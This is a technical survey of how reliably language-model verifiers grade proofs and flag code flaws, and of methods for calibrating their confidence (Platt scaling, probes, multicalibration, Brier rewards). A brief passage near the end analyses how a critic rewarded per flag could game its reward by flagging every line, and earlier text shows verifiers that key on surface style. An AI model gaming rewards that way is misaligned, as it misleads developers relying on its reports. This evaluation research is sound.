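Neither a reference solution nor a majority vote over five judgements stopped GPT-5 from accepting flawed proofs. If each judgement had an independent 14.6% chance of accepting a flawed proof, a majority of five would accept one 2.5% of the time, or about one of 48 proofs. GPT-5 must therefore have repeatedly accepted the same flawed proofs.

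The prompt's wording made a large difference for a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, which judged 204 proofs from recent competitions. Under a general-purpose prompt, it accepted nearly every sound proof, but only 18% of the proofs it accepted were sound. A stricter prompt designed for olympiad proofs raised that share to 58%, but the model then rejected 13% of the sound proofs.

Some verifiers may also respond to style more than to mathematics. Mahdavi and colleagues wrote a trivial rule for judging proofs in a public graded collection. It rejected any proof whose problem mentioned a triangle, and otherwise accepted only text containing a line of three dashes. The rule was right 65% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4.1. It worked because language models often failed at geometry and the models that wrote the best proofs happened to separate sections with dashes. A verifier could learn such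 patterns, appear well calibrated on similar proofs, and fail on proofs written by a different model.

After Qwen3-30B was trained on human grades, 54% of the proofs it accepted under a third prompt were sound, up from 23%. Mahdavi and colleagues also tested it on problems with numerical answers, using equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. On these problems, 63% of the solutions it accepted had the right answer, up from 60%, which was within the normal variation between runs. They suspect that the model had mostly learned to notice features such as missing justifications.

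### Grades that are too generous

Planting errors in known places gives a more controlled test. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, took correct solutions to the six USAMO 2025 problems and inserted errors that should reduce the score by a certain number of points under marking schemes from MathArena, a project that tests language models on mathematics competitions. Two experts graded the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7.

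The study measures agreement using a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large differences in grade more than small ones. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.76. None of the 14 models in the main comparison reached 0.70, even with a reference solution and the marking scheme. Without these aids, the best model reached 0.53.

Three of the four models in a more detailed comparison graded too high. The table shows the average difference, in points, between each model's grade and the experts' grade when the model had the reference solution and marking scheme.

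| Model | One grade | Majority of 16 | MABGrader |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.69 | −0.62 | −0.60 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | +2.24 | +2.15 | +0.20 |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Preview | +1.35 | +1.38 | +0.34 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +1.73 | +1.81 | −0.98 |

Majority voting barely changed these averages. The researchers had set the models to vary little between runs, which left voting less to correct.

MABGrader, the study's own method, has the model argue for each possible grade and then rate how fair each justification is. It uses more of its 16 rounds on grades whose justifications have scored well. This removed most of the over-grading by Kimi and Gemini, but large errors in both directions can still average out to near zero. Kimi's typical (root-mean-square) error was still 2.65 points, compared with 1.09 between the two experts. MABGrader also records a stated confidence for each grade, but none of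 the study's seven measures tests whether that confidence is accurate.

How generously a model grades can depend on the materials it is given. In a separate test with reasoning turned off, Qwen3.5-27B's grades were 1.5 points too high when it had the reference solution and marking scheme, and 3.4 points too low when it had neither.

### Sound notation mistaken for an error

On research-level proofs, verifiers missed real flaws and reported false ones. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, June 2026) tested several methods on 21 proofs from First Proof, a set of research problems for AI. Experts had judged 11 of the proofs sound and 10 flawed. To get credit for a flawed proof, a verifier had to reject it and identify a step that was actually wrong. The results are averages over three runs.

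| Method | Flawed proofs missed, of 10 | Sound proofs rejected, of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 2.33 | 2.67 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof with a strict prompt | 2 | 3.67 |
| Codex 5.4, sentence by sentence | 1 | 2 |
| Sun's step-by-step agent | 0 | 3 |

Sun's agent tries to rewrite each step in more detail, listing which facts come from the proof, which come from outside sources and which are trivial. It marks a step "flawed" only if it can point to a specific error, and then checks that error again. If it can neither confirm nor refute a step, it leaves the step "open". After five rounds without progress it rejects the proof.

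The agent caught all ten flawed proofs, including one that every other method had accepted because it presented false claims in a rigorous style. With only ten cases, however, its true miss rate could be as high as 26%. Its overall accuracy, 18 out of 21, matched that of the sentence-by-sentence method, because it missed one fewer flaw but rejected one more sound proof.

All three of its mistaken rejections involved conventions that the proofs didn't state. In one, specialists assume that a certain kind of group can be represented by matrices, but the general definition doesn't guarantee this. In the other two, the proof divided by numbers that experts in the area assume are positive, but the stated conditions allowed them to be zero. As with the bug reports on the Easter function, the model had read the text correctly but didn't know what its authors intended. Whether such a flag is false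 depends on the reader, since a specialist would dismiss it but a student might want the missing assumption written down.

A rejection by this agent also doesn't always mean that it claims to have found a flaw, since an "open" step may only mean that the agent couldn't complete the argument. A user would need to see claimed flaws and incomplete arguments separately, just as a forecast of failure needs to be separate from a claim that a step is wrong.

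Gemini 3.1 Pro classified all 21 proofs correctly when Sun simply asked it to find flaws or nontrivial gaps. Sun suspects the model had seen public discussions of these problems during training. If so, its perfect score would be weak evidence of how well it judges proofs that nobody had discussed.

### Judging one proposed error at a time

The closest evidence on individual flags comes from *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, October 2026). Its method, OSVerify, has a model search for possible errors in the whole proof and in progressively smaller parts of it. Then, with the full proof in view, the model judges each possible error separately as not real, real but minor, or serious enough to invalidate the proof.

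With GPT-OSS-120B on research-level proofs, AUROC was 0.90 when the model was asked about one proposed error and 0.68 when it was asked about the whole proof. The first figure measures how well it ranked proposed errors and the second how well it ranked proofs, so part of the difference may arise because many proposed errors are easy to dismiss. Still, the better discrimination carried over to decisions about whole proofs. When Nie and colleagues allowed at most 5% of sound proofs to be rejected, OSVerify rejected 58% of the flawed ones, compared with 36% for ordinary voting. They chose the cutoffs on the test proofs, so results on new proofs could be worse.

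Each proposed error gets a score equal to the share of 16 judgements that rate it as serious. Nie and colleagues explicitly do not address calibration, and there is reason not to read this score as the probability that a flaw exists. A real but minor error should score close to zero, and agreement between runs of one model measures its consistency, not its accuracy, as with repeated audits of code.

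The score for a whole proof is the highest score of any proposed error, so a sound proof with more false flags is more likely to be rejected. If each false flag has an independent 5% chance of exceeding the cutoff, a sound proof with one false flag is rejected 5% of the time, and one with 20 is rejected 64% of the time. A cutoff chosen on short proofs could therefore reject far too many long ones, even if the model judged each flag equally well in both.

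Nie and colleagues also ran OSVerify with stronger models on 11 mathematical papers released by OpenAI. In every paper, it found mistakes that OpenAI's internal models had missed. Experts confirmed the mistakes, though the main conclusions held after revision.

OSVerify also found an error in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 50 years. Human reviewers and 12 rounds of review with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro had missed it. If each round had had an independent 50% chance of catching the error, all 12 would have missed it about once in 4,000 cases, so these models probably tend to overlook this error. This case doesn't show how often such reviews fail, because the error was found only after every earlier check had missed it.

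## Repairing a critic's confidence: fitted corrections, internal probes and training

The cheapest way to repair a critic's confidence is to have people check some of its flags, then fit a formula that converts each stated confidence into a probability that the flaw is real. A developer with access to the model's internals can train a small classifier to estimate that probability from them, and a company that trains its own models can reward well-calibrated confidence directly. The studies below tested these methods on verdicts, answers to questions and revised code, but not on confidence in individual flags, so their results are only indirect evidence about critics.

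### Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Temperature scaling works on the log-odds of a confidence $p$, which are $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. It divides them by a number $T$, the temperature, and converts the result back into a probability:

$$p' = \sigma(z/T), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

A temperature above 1 pulls every confidence towards 50%. The developer chooses the $T$ that best fits a set of checked flags. Among the 100 flags in the opening section, 70% of those at 0.95 were real, as were 60% of those at 0.80 and 50% of those at 0.60. The best temperature for these flags is about 3.5. A confidence of 0.95 has log-odds of 2.94, and dividing by 3.5 gives 0.84, or a probability of 0.70. The other two confidences become 0.60 and 0.53, so this one parameter removes almost all of the overconfidence.

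Dividing log-odds by a positive number can't change their sign, so a confidence above 50% always stays above 50%. If only 20% of the flags at 0.95 were real, no temperature could correct them. Platt scaling solves this by adding an intercept:

$$p' = \sigma(wz + \beta).$$

Temperature scaling is the special case of Platt scaling in which $w = 1/T$ and $\beta = 0$. Some researchers use the raw score instead of $z$. On the 100 flags, the best fit is $w = 0.32$ and $\beta = -0.09$, which gives 0.70, 0.59 and 0.51. The intercept has little effect here but a large one when the base rate changes. For example, the base-rate correction for citations, which turned 90% into 13%, is equivalent to Platt scaling with $w = 1$ and $\beta = -4.06$.

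Isotonic regression replaces each confidence with the share of flags at that level that are real, without assuming a formula for the correction. It merges neighbouring levels wherever that share falls as confidence rises. Suppose 7 of 10 flags with confidence 0.70 are real, but only 15 of 30 with confidence 0.80. The share falls from 70% to 50%, so isotonic regression pools the two levels and gives all 40 flags a confidence of $22/40 = 0.55$.

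None of these corrections can make a critic better at telling real flags from false ones. If a correction $f$ is strictly increasing, then

$$f(c_i) > f(c_j) \iff c_i > c_j,$$

so the order of the flags and their AUROC stay the same, as they did for the 100 flags. Temperature scaling is always strictly increasing, and Platt scaling is whenever $w$ is positive. Isotonic regression can create ties, as it did for the 40 flags, but never reverses the order of two flags.

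### A good correction applied to a poor score

Fitted corrections can fail when the original score contains little information. In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested Platt scaling on 14 open models' confidence that their code revisions were correct. The models fixed 777 bugs and 1,041 vulnerabilities, and revised code in response to 900 review comments.

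When Lin and colleagues used the average token probability as the score, Platt scaling often gave almost every revision the same confidence. This happened for five of the 14 models on bug fixes when a fix had to match the human one exactly to count as correct, and for 11 on vulnerabilities when a fix had to pass automated checks. The average probability was nearly the same for correct and incorrect revisions, so the fitted formula gave almost all of them a confidence close to the overall success rate, which is useless for choosing which revisions to check.

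The lowest token probability in each revision worked much better. For the earlier 200-token program with one doubtful choice about storing passwords, it would be 0.2, while the average would be 0.982. After Platt scaling, the lowest probability had an ECE of 0.04 to 0.08 on bug fixes, and its values covered five to nine of the ten confidence bins.

With Llama-3.1-8B, a developer who looked only at ECE would have chosen the wrong confidence measure. On exact bug fixes, ECE was 0.03 with the average token probability and 0.05 with the lowest token probability. But the Brier score was 0.21 with the average, hardly better than the 0.22 from a constant guess, and 0.16 with the lowest.

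### Reading confidence from a judge's activations

A linear probe can use information that never appears in the model's answer. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. In December 2025, a team at Meta used probes in *Calibrating LLM Judges* to estimate whether an AI judge had picked the better of two answers. If $h$ is the list of activations at the last token, the probe's estimate is

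$$\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b,$$

cut off at 0 and 1. The team labelled each of the judge's verdicts as right or wrong, and chose the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to minimize the Brier score of the estimates. Only the probe learns from these labels, and the judge stays unchanged. The prompt told judges to express any uncertainty while reasoning, so the probe could also draw on hedging in their words. Activations from the middle layers worked best.

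The team trained a probe for each of eight open judges with between 8 and 109 billion parameters, using 4,000 labelled verdicts per probe. Half the verdicts came from pairs of answers in which people had chosen the better one, and half from pairs in which one answer was objectively correct, on subjects such as mathematics and coding. The team tested the probes on other pairs from the same two collections and on two benchmarks not used in training, JudgeBench and RewardBench.

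They compared the probes with each judge's stated confidence and with the share of ten runs that agreed on a verdict. The table gives the average ECE over the eight judges.

| Test data | Stated confidence | Ten votes | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectively correct answers | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Human preferences | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| JudgeBench (unfamiliar) | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| RewardBench (unfamiliar) | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

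The probes had the lowest average error on three of the four test sets, including JudgeBench. They also used about a tenth as much computing as voting, because the judge ran only once.

However, the comparison favoured the probes, which were trained on 4,000 labels while the other methods used none. A fairer comparison would have used the same labels to fit Platt scaling to the stated confidence.

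Judging by the probes' AUROC, a fitted formula might have done nearly as well. On JudgeBench, the probes averaged 0.62 across the seven judges with published figures, compared with 0.60 for stated confidence, so they were only slightly better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. Most of their advantage in ECE on this benchmark probably came from correcting overconfidence, which a fitted formula can also do.

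The probes underestimated judges' accuracy on RewardBench, where judges were right about 86% of the time, compared with 67% on JudgeBench and 63% on human preferences. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned as a judge was right 94% of the time on RewardBench, but its probe had an ECE of 0.14. If the probe was underconfident throughout, its average estimate was only about 0.80. The probes had been trained mostly on harder comparisons, where judges were right less often, so their estimates were too low on easy ones.

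The Meta team suggests that this caution could be useful in medicine, law or finance, where trusting a wrong verdict is harmful. It could be a disadvantage in a critic, because a probe that gives real flaws too low a probability will put some of them below the threshold for showing a finding, and nobody will check them.

The amount of caution also depended on the training penalty. When the team trained the probe for the ordinary 70-billion-parameter Llama judge with the cross-entropy penalty instead, its ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.16 on human preferences but fell from 0.12 to 0.07 on RewardBench. In theory, true probabilities minimize both penalties, so the difference must come from the limits of a linear probe or from how it was trained. A developer therefore can't assume that a probe will be calibrated just because true probabilities minimize its training penalty in theory.

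A developer could build a probe for a critic by training it on the activations at the end of each flag, using flags that people had checked. This requires access to the activations, which commercial services generally don't provide. The probe may also need retraining whenever the critic changes.

### Groups of errors behind a calibrated score

A critic that is perfectly calibrated overall can still be predictably overconfident about some kinds of flaw and underconfident about others. Suppose it gives 100 flags a confidence of 0.70, and 70 are real. Half of the flags concern missing checks for empty values, and 45 of those 50 are real. The other half concern race conditions, which are bugs that depend on the timing of parallel operations, and only 25 of those 50 are real. The critic's confidence is therefore 20 percentage points too low for the missing checks and 20 too high for the race conditions.

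Multicalibration requires confidence to match observed frequencies at every confidence level within each of many groups. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) applied it to answers from language models. Their example is a model that is calibrated on average but underconfident about US state capitals and overconfident about citations for mathematical theorems.

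For the 100 flags, the correction would change the confidence from 0.70 to 0.90 for missing checks and to 0.50 for race conditions. Unlike Platt scaling, it would better separate real flags from false ones, because it uses the type of flaw as well as the original score. AUROC would rise from 0.5 to 0.74, and the Brier score would fall from 0.21 to 0.17.

Groups can overlap, so correcting one can disturb another. For example, a flag might concern a race condition in a file written by AI, which puts it in two groups. To handle this, the standard algorithm rounds all confidences to a grid and finds the combination of group and confidence level that contributes most to the squared error. It shifts the confidences there to match the observed frequency of real flaws, rounds again and repeats until every group's remaining error is below a chosen limit.

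Detommaso and colleagues find groups by clustering similar prompts or by having a language model answer yes-or-no questions about each prompt. A critic's developer could group flagged flaws by type, programming language and file length. But each added group leaves fewer examples per combination, and the algorithm can fit noise. To reduce this, they developed a version that corrects all examples in a group whose confidence is at or below a threshold, or at or above it, so each step uses more data.

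Lin and colleagues tried a related approach on code revisions. They grouped similar tasks by their text and confidence scores, and fitted a separate Platt correction to each group. For responses to review comments, they counted a revision as successful if it moved the code closer to the human version. With the lowest token probability as the confidence score, average ECE over the 14 models fell from 0.19 with a single correction to 0.10 with separate ones. The gains were much smaller for bugs and vulnerabilities.

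They attribute the large error on review comments to the variety of the tasks. The error may also arise because the single correction was fitted to one collection of comments, cleaned by a language model, and tested on a different, hand-checked one. The improvement may be somewhat overstated, because they searched up to 60 combinations of settings and reported the best results.

A developer who doesn't know which groups to look for can run an audit. The example of the model that confuses minutes with hours, described in the opening section, comes from Dey and colleagues, who also developed a test for such errors. Let $r = y - s$ be the difference between an outcome (1 if correct, 0 if not) and the corrected confidence. The test compares answers to different prompts and averages

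$$r\,r'\,k(x, x'),$$

where $k$ measures how similar the two cases are. If confidence is right for every kind of case, errors on similar cases cancel out and the average is zero. If similar cases tend to have errors in the same direction, it is positive.

In the minutes-and-hours example, every answer has a corrected confidence of 0.8. The 20% of answers that confuse units are all wrong, so $r$ is $-0.8$ for each, and it is $+0.2$ for all the others. The average of $r$ is zero, so an ordinary calibration check finds nothing. Now let $k$ be 1 for two answers of the same kind and 0 otherwise. The test then gives

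$$0.2^2 \times (-0.8)^2 + 0.8^2 \times 0.2^2 = 0.051,$$

and the hidden group shows up. The test works only if the measure of similarity reflects the relevant difference. If it had compared only the length of the answers, it might have missed the confusion altogether.

Dey and colleagues leave out pairs of answers to the same prompt, because these often share a mistake and can make a sound confidence score look faulty. An audit of a critic should likewise compare flags from different programs, since a critic that misunderstands one program may raise several false flags about it.

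### Rewarding a model for honest confidence

Reinforcement learning usually rewards a model for a correct answer and gives it nothing for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer, and the model has no reason to state low confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added the Brier score to the reward. If $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the model's stated confidence, the reward is

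$$R = y - (q - y)^2.$$

Suppose the answer has a true probability $p$ of being correct. The expected reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The last term is zero only when $q = p$, so the model does best by reporting the true probability. Its average reward is then $p^2$, which increases with $p$, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

Not every proper scoring rule has this second property. With the logarithmic score, an answer whose stated confidence equals its probability $p$ of being right would get an average reward of $p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$. At $p = 0.5$, this is $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$. A model could get a higher reward, exactly zero, by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero.

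Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so the model often lacked the information it needed. The table compares the result with ordinary training that rewards only correctness. The figures for unfamiliar questions are averages across six other datasets.

| Measure | Familiar, ordinary reward | Familiar, Brier reward | Unfamiliar, ordinary reward | Unfamiliar, Brier reward |
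|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 63.0% | 62.1% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| ECE | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

With the ordinary reward, the model must have stated nearly 100% confidence in everything, since its ECE on familiar questions equals its error rate. The Brier reward made its confidence useful with almost no loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar questions, AUROC barely dropped but ECE rose to 0.21. The model's stated confidence still separated its better answers from its worse ones, but was no longer reliable as a probability.

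*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, April 2026) reported a similar improvement on factual questions. Its reward is $2q - q^2$ for a correct answer and $-q^2$ for a wrong one, which is equivalent to the reward above. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. Giving every answer the same confidence would have produced a Brier score of 0.23 at best, so the trained confidence must separate right answers from wrong ones to some extent, which lowering every number equally could not do.

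Guo and colleagues also compared the method with temperature scaling on five sets of questions. The trained model had an ECE of 0.036, compared with 0.185 for the original model after temperature scaling. Temperature scaling was a weak baseline here because only about a quarter of the original model's answers were right. Most of its confidences therefore needed to move from above 50% to below it, which the standard formula cannot do. The comparison didn't include Platt scaling, which can make that correction.

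The trained model's internal representations hardly changed. This suggests that the original model already contained much of the information about whether its answers were right, and that training taught it to use that information when stating its confidence as a number. A probe also relies on the model already containing this information.

Asking a model to reconsider its confidence is less effective than training it. When Zong, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models critique their own answers and confidence over several rounds in *CritiCal*, calibration got worse on factual questions and improved only slightly in mathematics. They then trained models on GPT-4o's written explanations of why a stated confidence was too high or too low. ECE for Qwen-2.5-7B fell from 0.226 to 0.179 on a set of questions that require several facts, but only from 0.195 to 0.194 on a set of single-fact questions.

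All of these results concern a model's confidence in its own answers. Rewarding a critic in the same way would create a new problem, because a critic decides how many flags to raise. If it earned the same reward for each flag, a flag with honestly reported confidence $p$ would have an expected reward of $p^2$. Since this is never negative, the critic would gain by flagging every line of a program, with very low confidence for most of them. Subtracting a fixed penalty $c$ for each flag would prevent this, because a flag would then increase the expected reward only if $p^2 > c$. For example, a penalty of 0.04 would discourage flags with less than a 20% chance of being real, which is close to the 21% threshold calculated earlier for showing a finding to a developer.

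### Combining several judges

A team can also combine the judgements of several models. The simplest way is a majority vote, which ignores how confident each judge is. Weighting votes by confidence uses that information but can give overconfident judges too much influence. Suppose three judges call a flag false with a confidence of 0.6 each, and two call it real with a confidence of 0.95 each. The two would win the weighted vote by 1.9 to 1.8. If their confidence is 0.95 on everything, as it was for some of the citation checkers, their votes shouldn't count for more. Correcting each judge's confidence before combining the votes would reduce this problem.

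Tian and colleagues use another model, which they call a fuser, to read the judges' verdicts and written reasons and make the final decision. They report that the fuser improved both accuracy and calibration on JudgeBench. It can give more weight to one judge that points to a specific mistake than to several that only assert a verdict, but it can't easily correct an error that all the judges share.

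### How many checked flags a correction needs

Every method that fits or trains on outcomes needs to know which flags were real, and checking them is expensive. To estimate the share of real flags at one confidence level to within a margin $m$, with 95% confidence, a developer needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,q(1-q)}{m^2}$$

checked flags, where $q$ is the true share. If 70% are real, a margin of 10 percentage points requires 81 flags and a margin of 5 points requires 323. If each flag takes an hour to check, that is about two weeks of work or about eight. The cost applies to every confidence level, and again to every group with its own correction.

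Platt scaling needs fewer flags because it estimates only two numbers for all levels together, but 100 checked flags may still be too few. For the 100 flags in the opening section, the 95% confidence interval for $w$ runs from about $-0.07$ to 0.72. This includes zero, which would mean that the critic's confidence had no bearing on whether a flag was real. With 400 flags in the same proportions, the interval would narrow to between 0.12 and 0.52, which would exclude zero but leave the strength of the relationship uncertain.

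The published studies used far more labels than most software projects could collect by hand.

| Method | Labelled examples used for fitting or training |
|---|---|
| Platt scaling for code revisions (Lin and colleagues) | 1,615 to 1,917 |
| Training on written critiques (Zong and colleagues) | 2,000 |
| Linear probe (*Calibrating LLM Judges*) | 4,000 |
| Brier reward (Damani and colleagues) | 20,000 |

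The researchers could collect this many labels because they used answer keys, existing human choices or known fixes, and these numbers are not minimum requirements. Checking 4,000 flags by hand, at an hour each, would take one person about two years. Lin and colleagues required at least 50 examples in each group that received its own Platt correction, so ten groups would need at least 500 checked flags.

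A team can reduce the work of verification by starting with flags that are easy to check, such as those whose flaw a short program can reproduce. But a correction fitted only to these flags may not work for the rest, which are probably also harder for the critic to judge.

### Correcting confidence on new material

A developer often has checked flags from old projects but none from a new one. Dey and colleagues propose a way to adjust a correction for new material without labels from it. They train a probe on labelled examples from the old material and use it to estimate the chance that each new answer is correct. They then use isotonic regression to fit the original confidence scores to these estimates instead of to real outcomes. Once fitted, the correction takes only the original score as input.

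The probe's mistakes don't harm the correction if they cancel out among answers with the same original score. In one simulation, three probes had equally large errors. Two had errors that cancelled out at each score, and they produced almost perfect corrections. The third was always off by 0.08, and its correction was off by the same amount.

With 500 labelled prompts from the old material and 500 unlabelled ones from the new, this method reduced squared error by 4.9% to 16.4% compared with isotonic regression on the old labels alone. The improvement held for both small models tested, across changes in difficulty, task and subject. Using the probe's estimates directly did even better in all six settings, because the correction discards what the probe has learned beyond the original score. On harder mathematics problems, the method improved on the old correction for a Llama model but was slightly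 worse for a Qwen model.

A developer therefore needs some labels from the new material to check whether a correction helps. Dey and colleagues use a test that works like a series of bets. For each newly labelled prompt $j$, let $D_j$ be the change in squared error under the correction, which is negative if the correction helps, and let $B$ be its largest possible size. Starting from a stake of 1, the test computes

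$$E = \prod_{j}\left(1 - s\,\frac{D_j}{B}\right),$$

where $s$ is the fraction of the stake bet each time. (They average the result over five values of $s$.) If the correction doesn't help, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ends at 20 or more is at most 5%. A developer who adopts a single proposed correction only when $E$ reaches 20 will therefore accept a useless one at most 5% of the time.

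In 43% of 47,400 replays of their data, this test adopted a correction or a new predictor that actually lowered the error, compared with 15% for a more conventional test. In most of the other replays, it kept the original score, either because no alternative was better or because there were too few labels to show that one was.

Lower average error doesn't guarantee better decisions. Dey and colleagues simulated a system that accepts an answer if its confidence is at least 0.90 and otherwise sends it to a person. Before they adapted the Qwen model's correction to harder mathematics problems, the highest confidence was 0.900015, and the system accepted 73% of the answers. Afterwards, the highest confidence was 0.899516, so the system accepted none.
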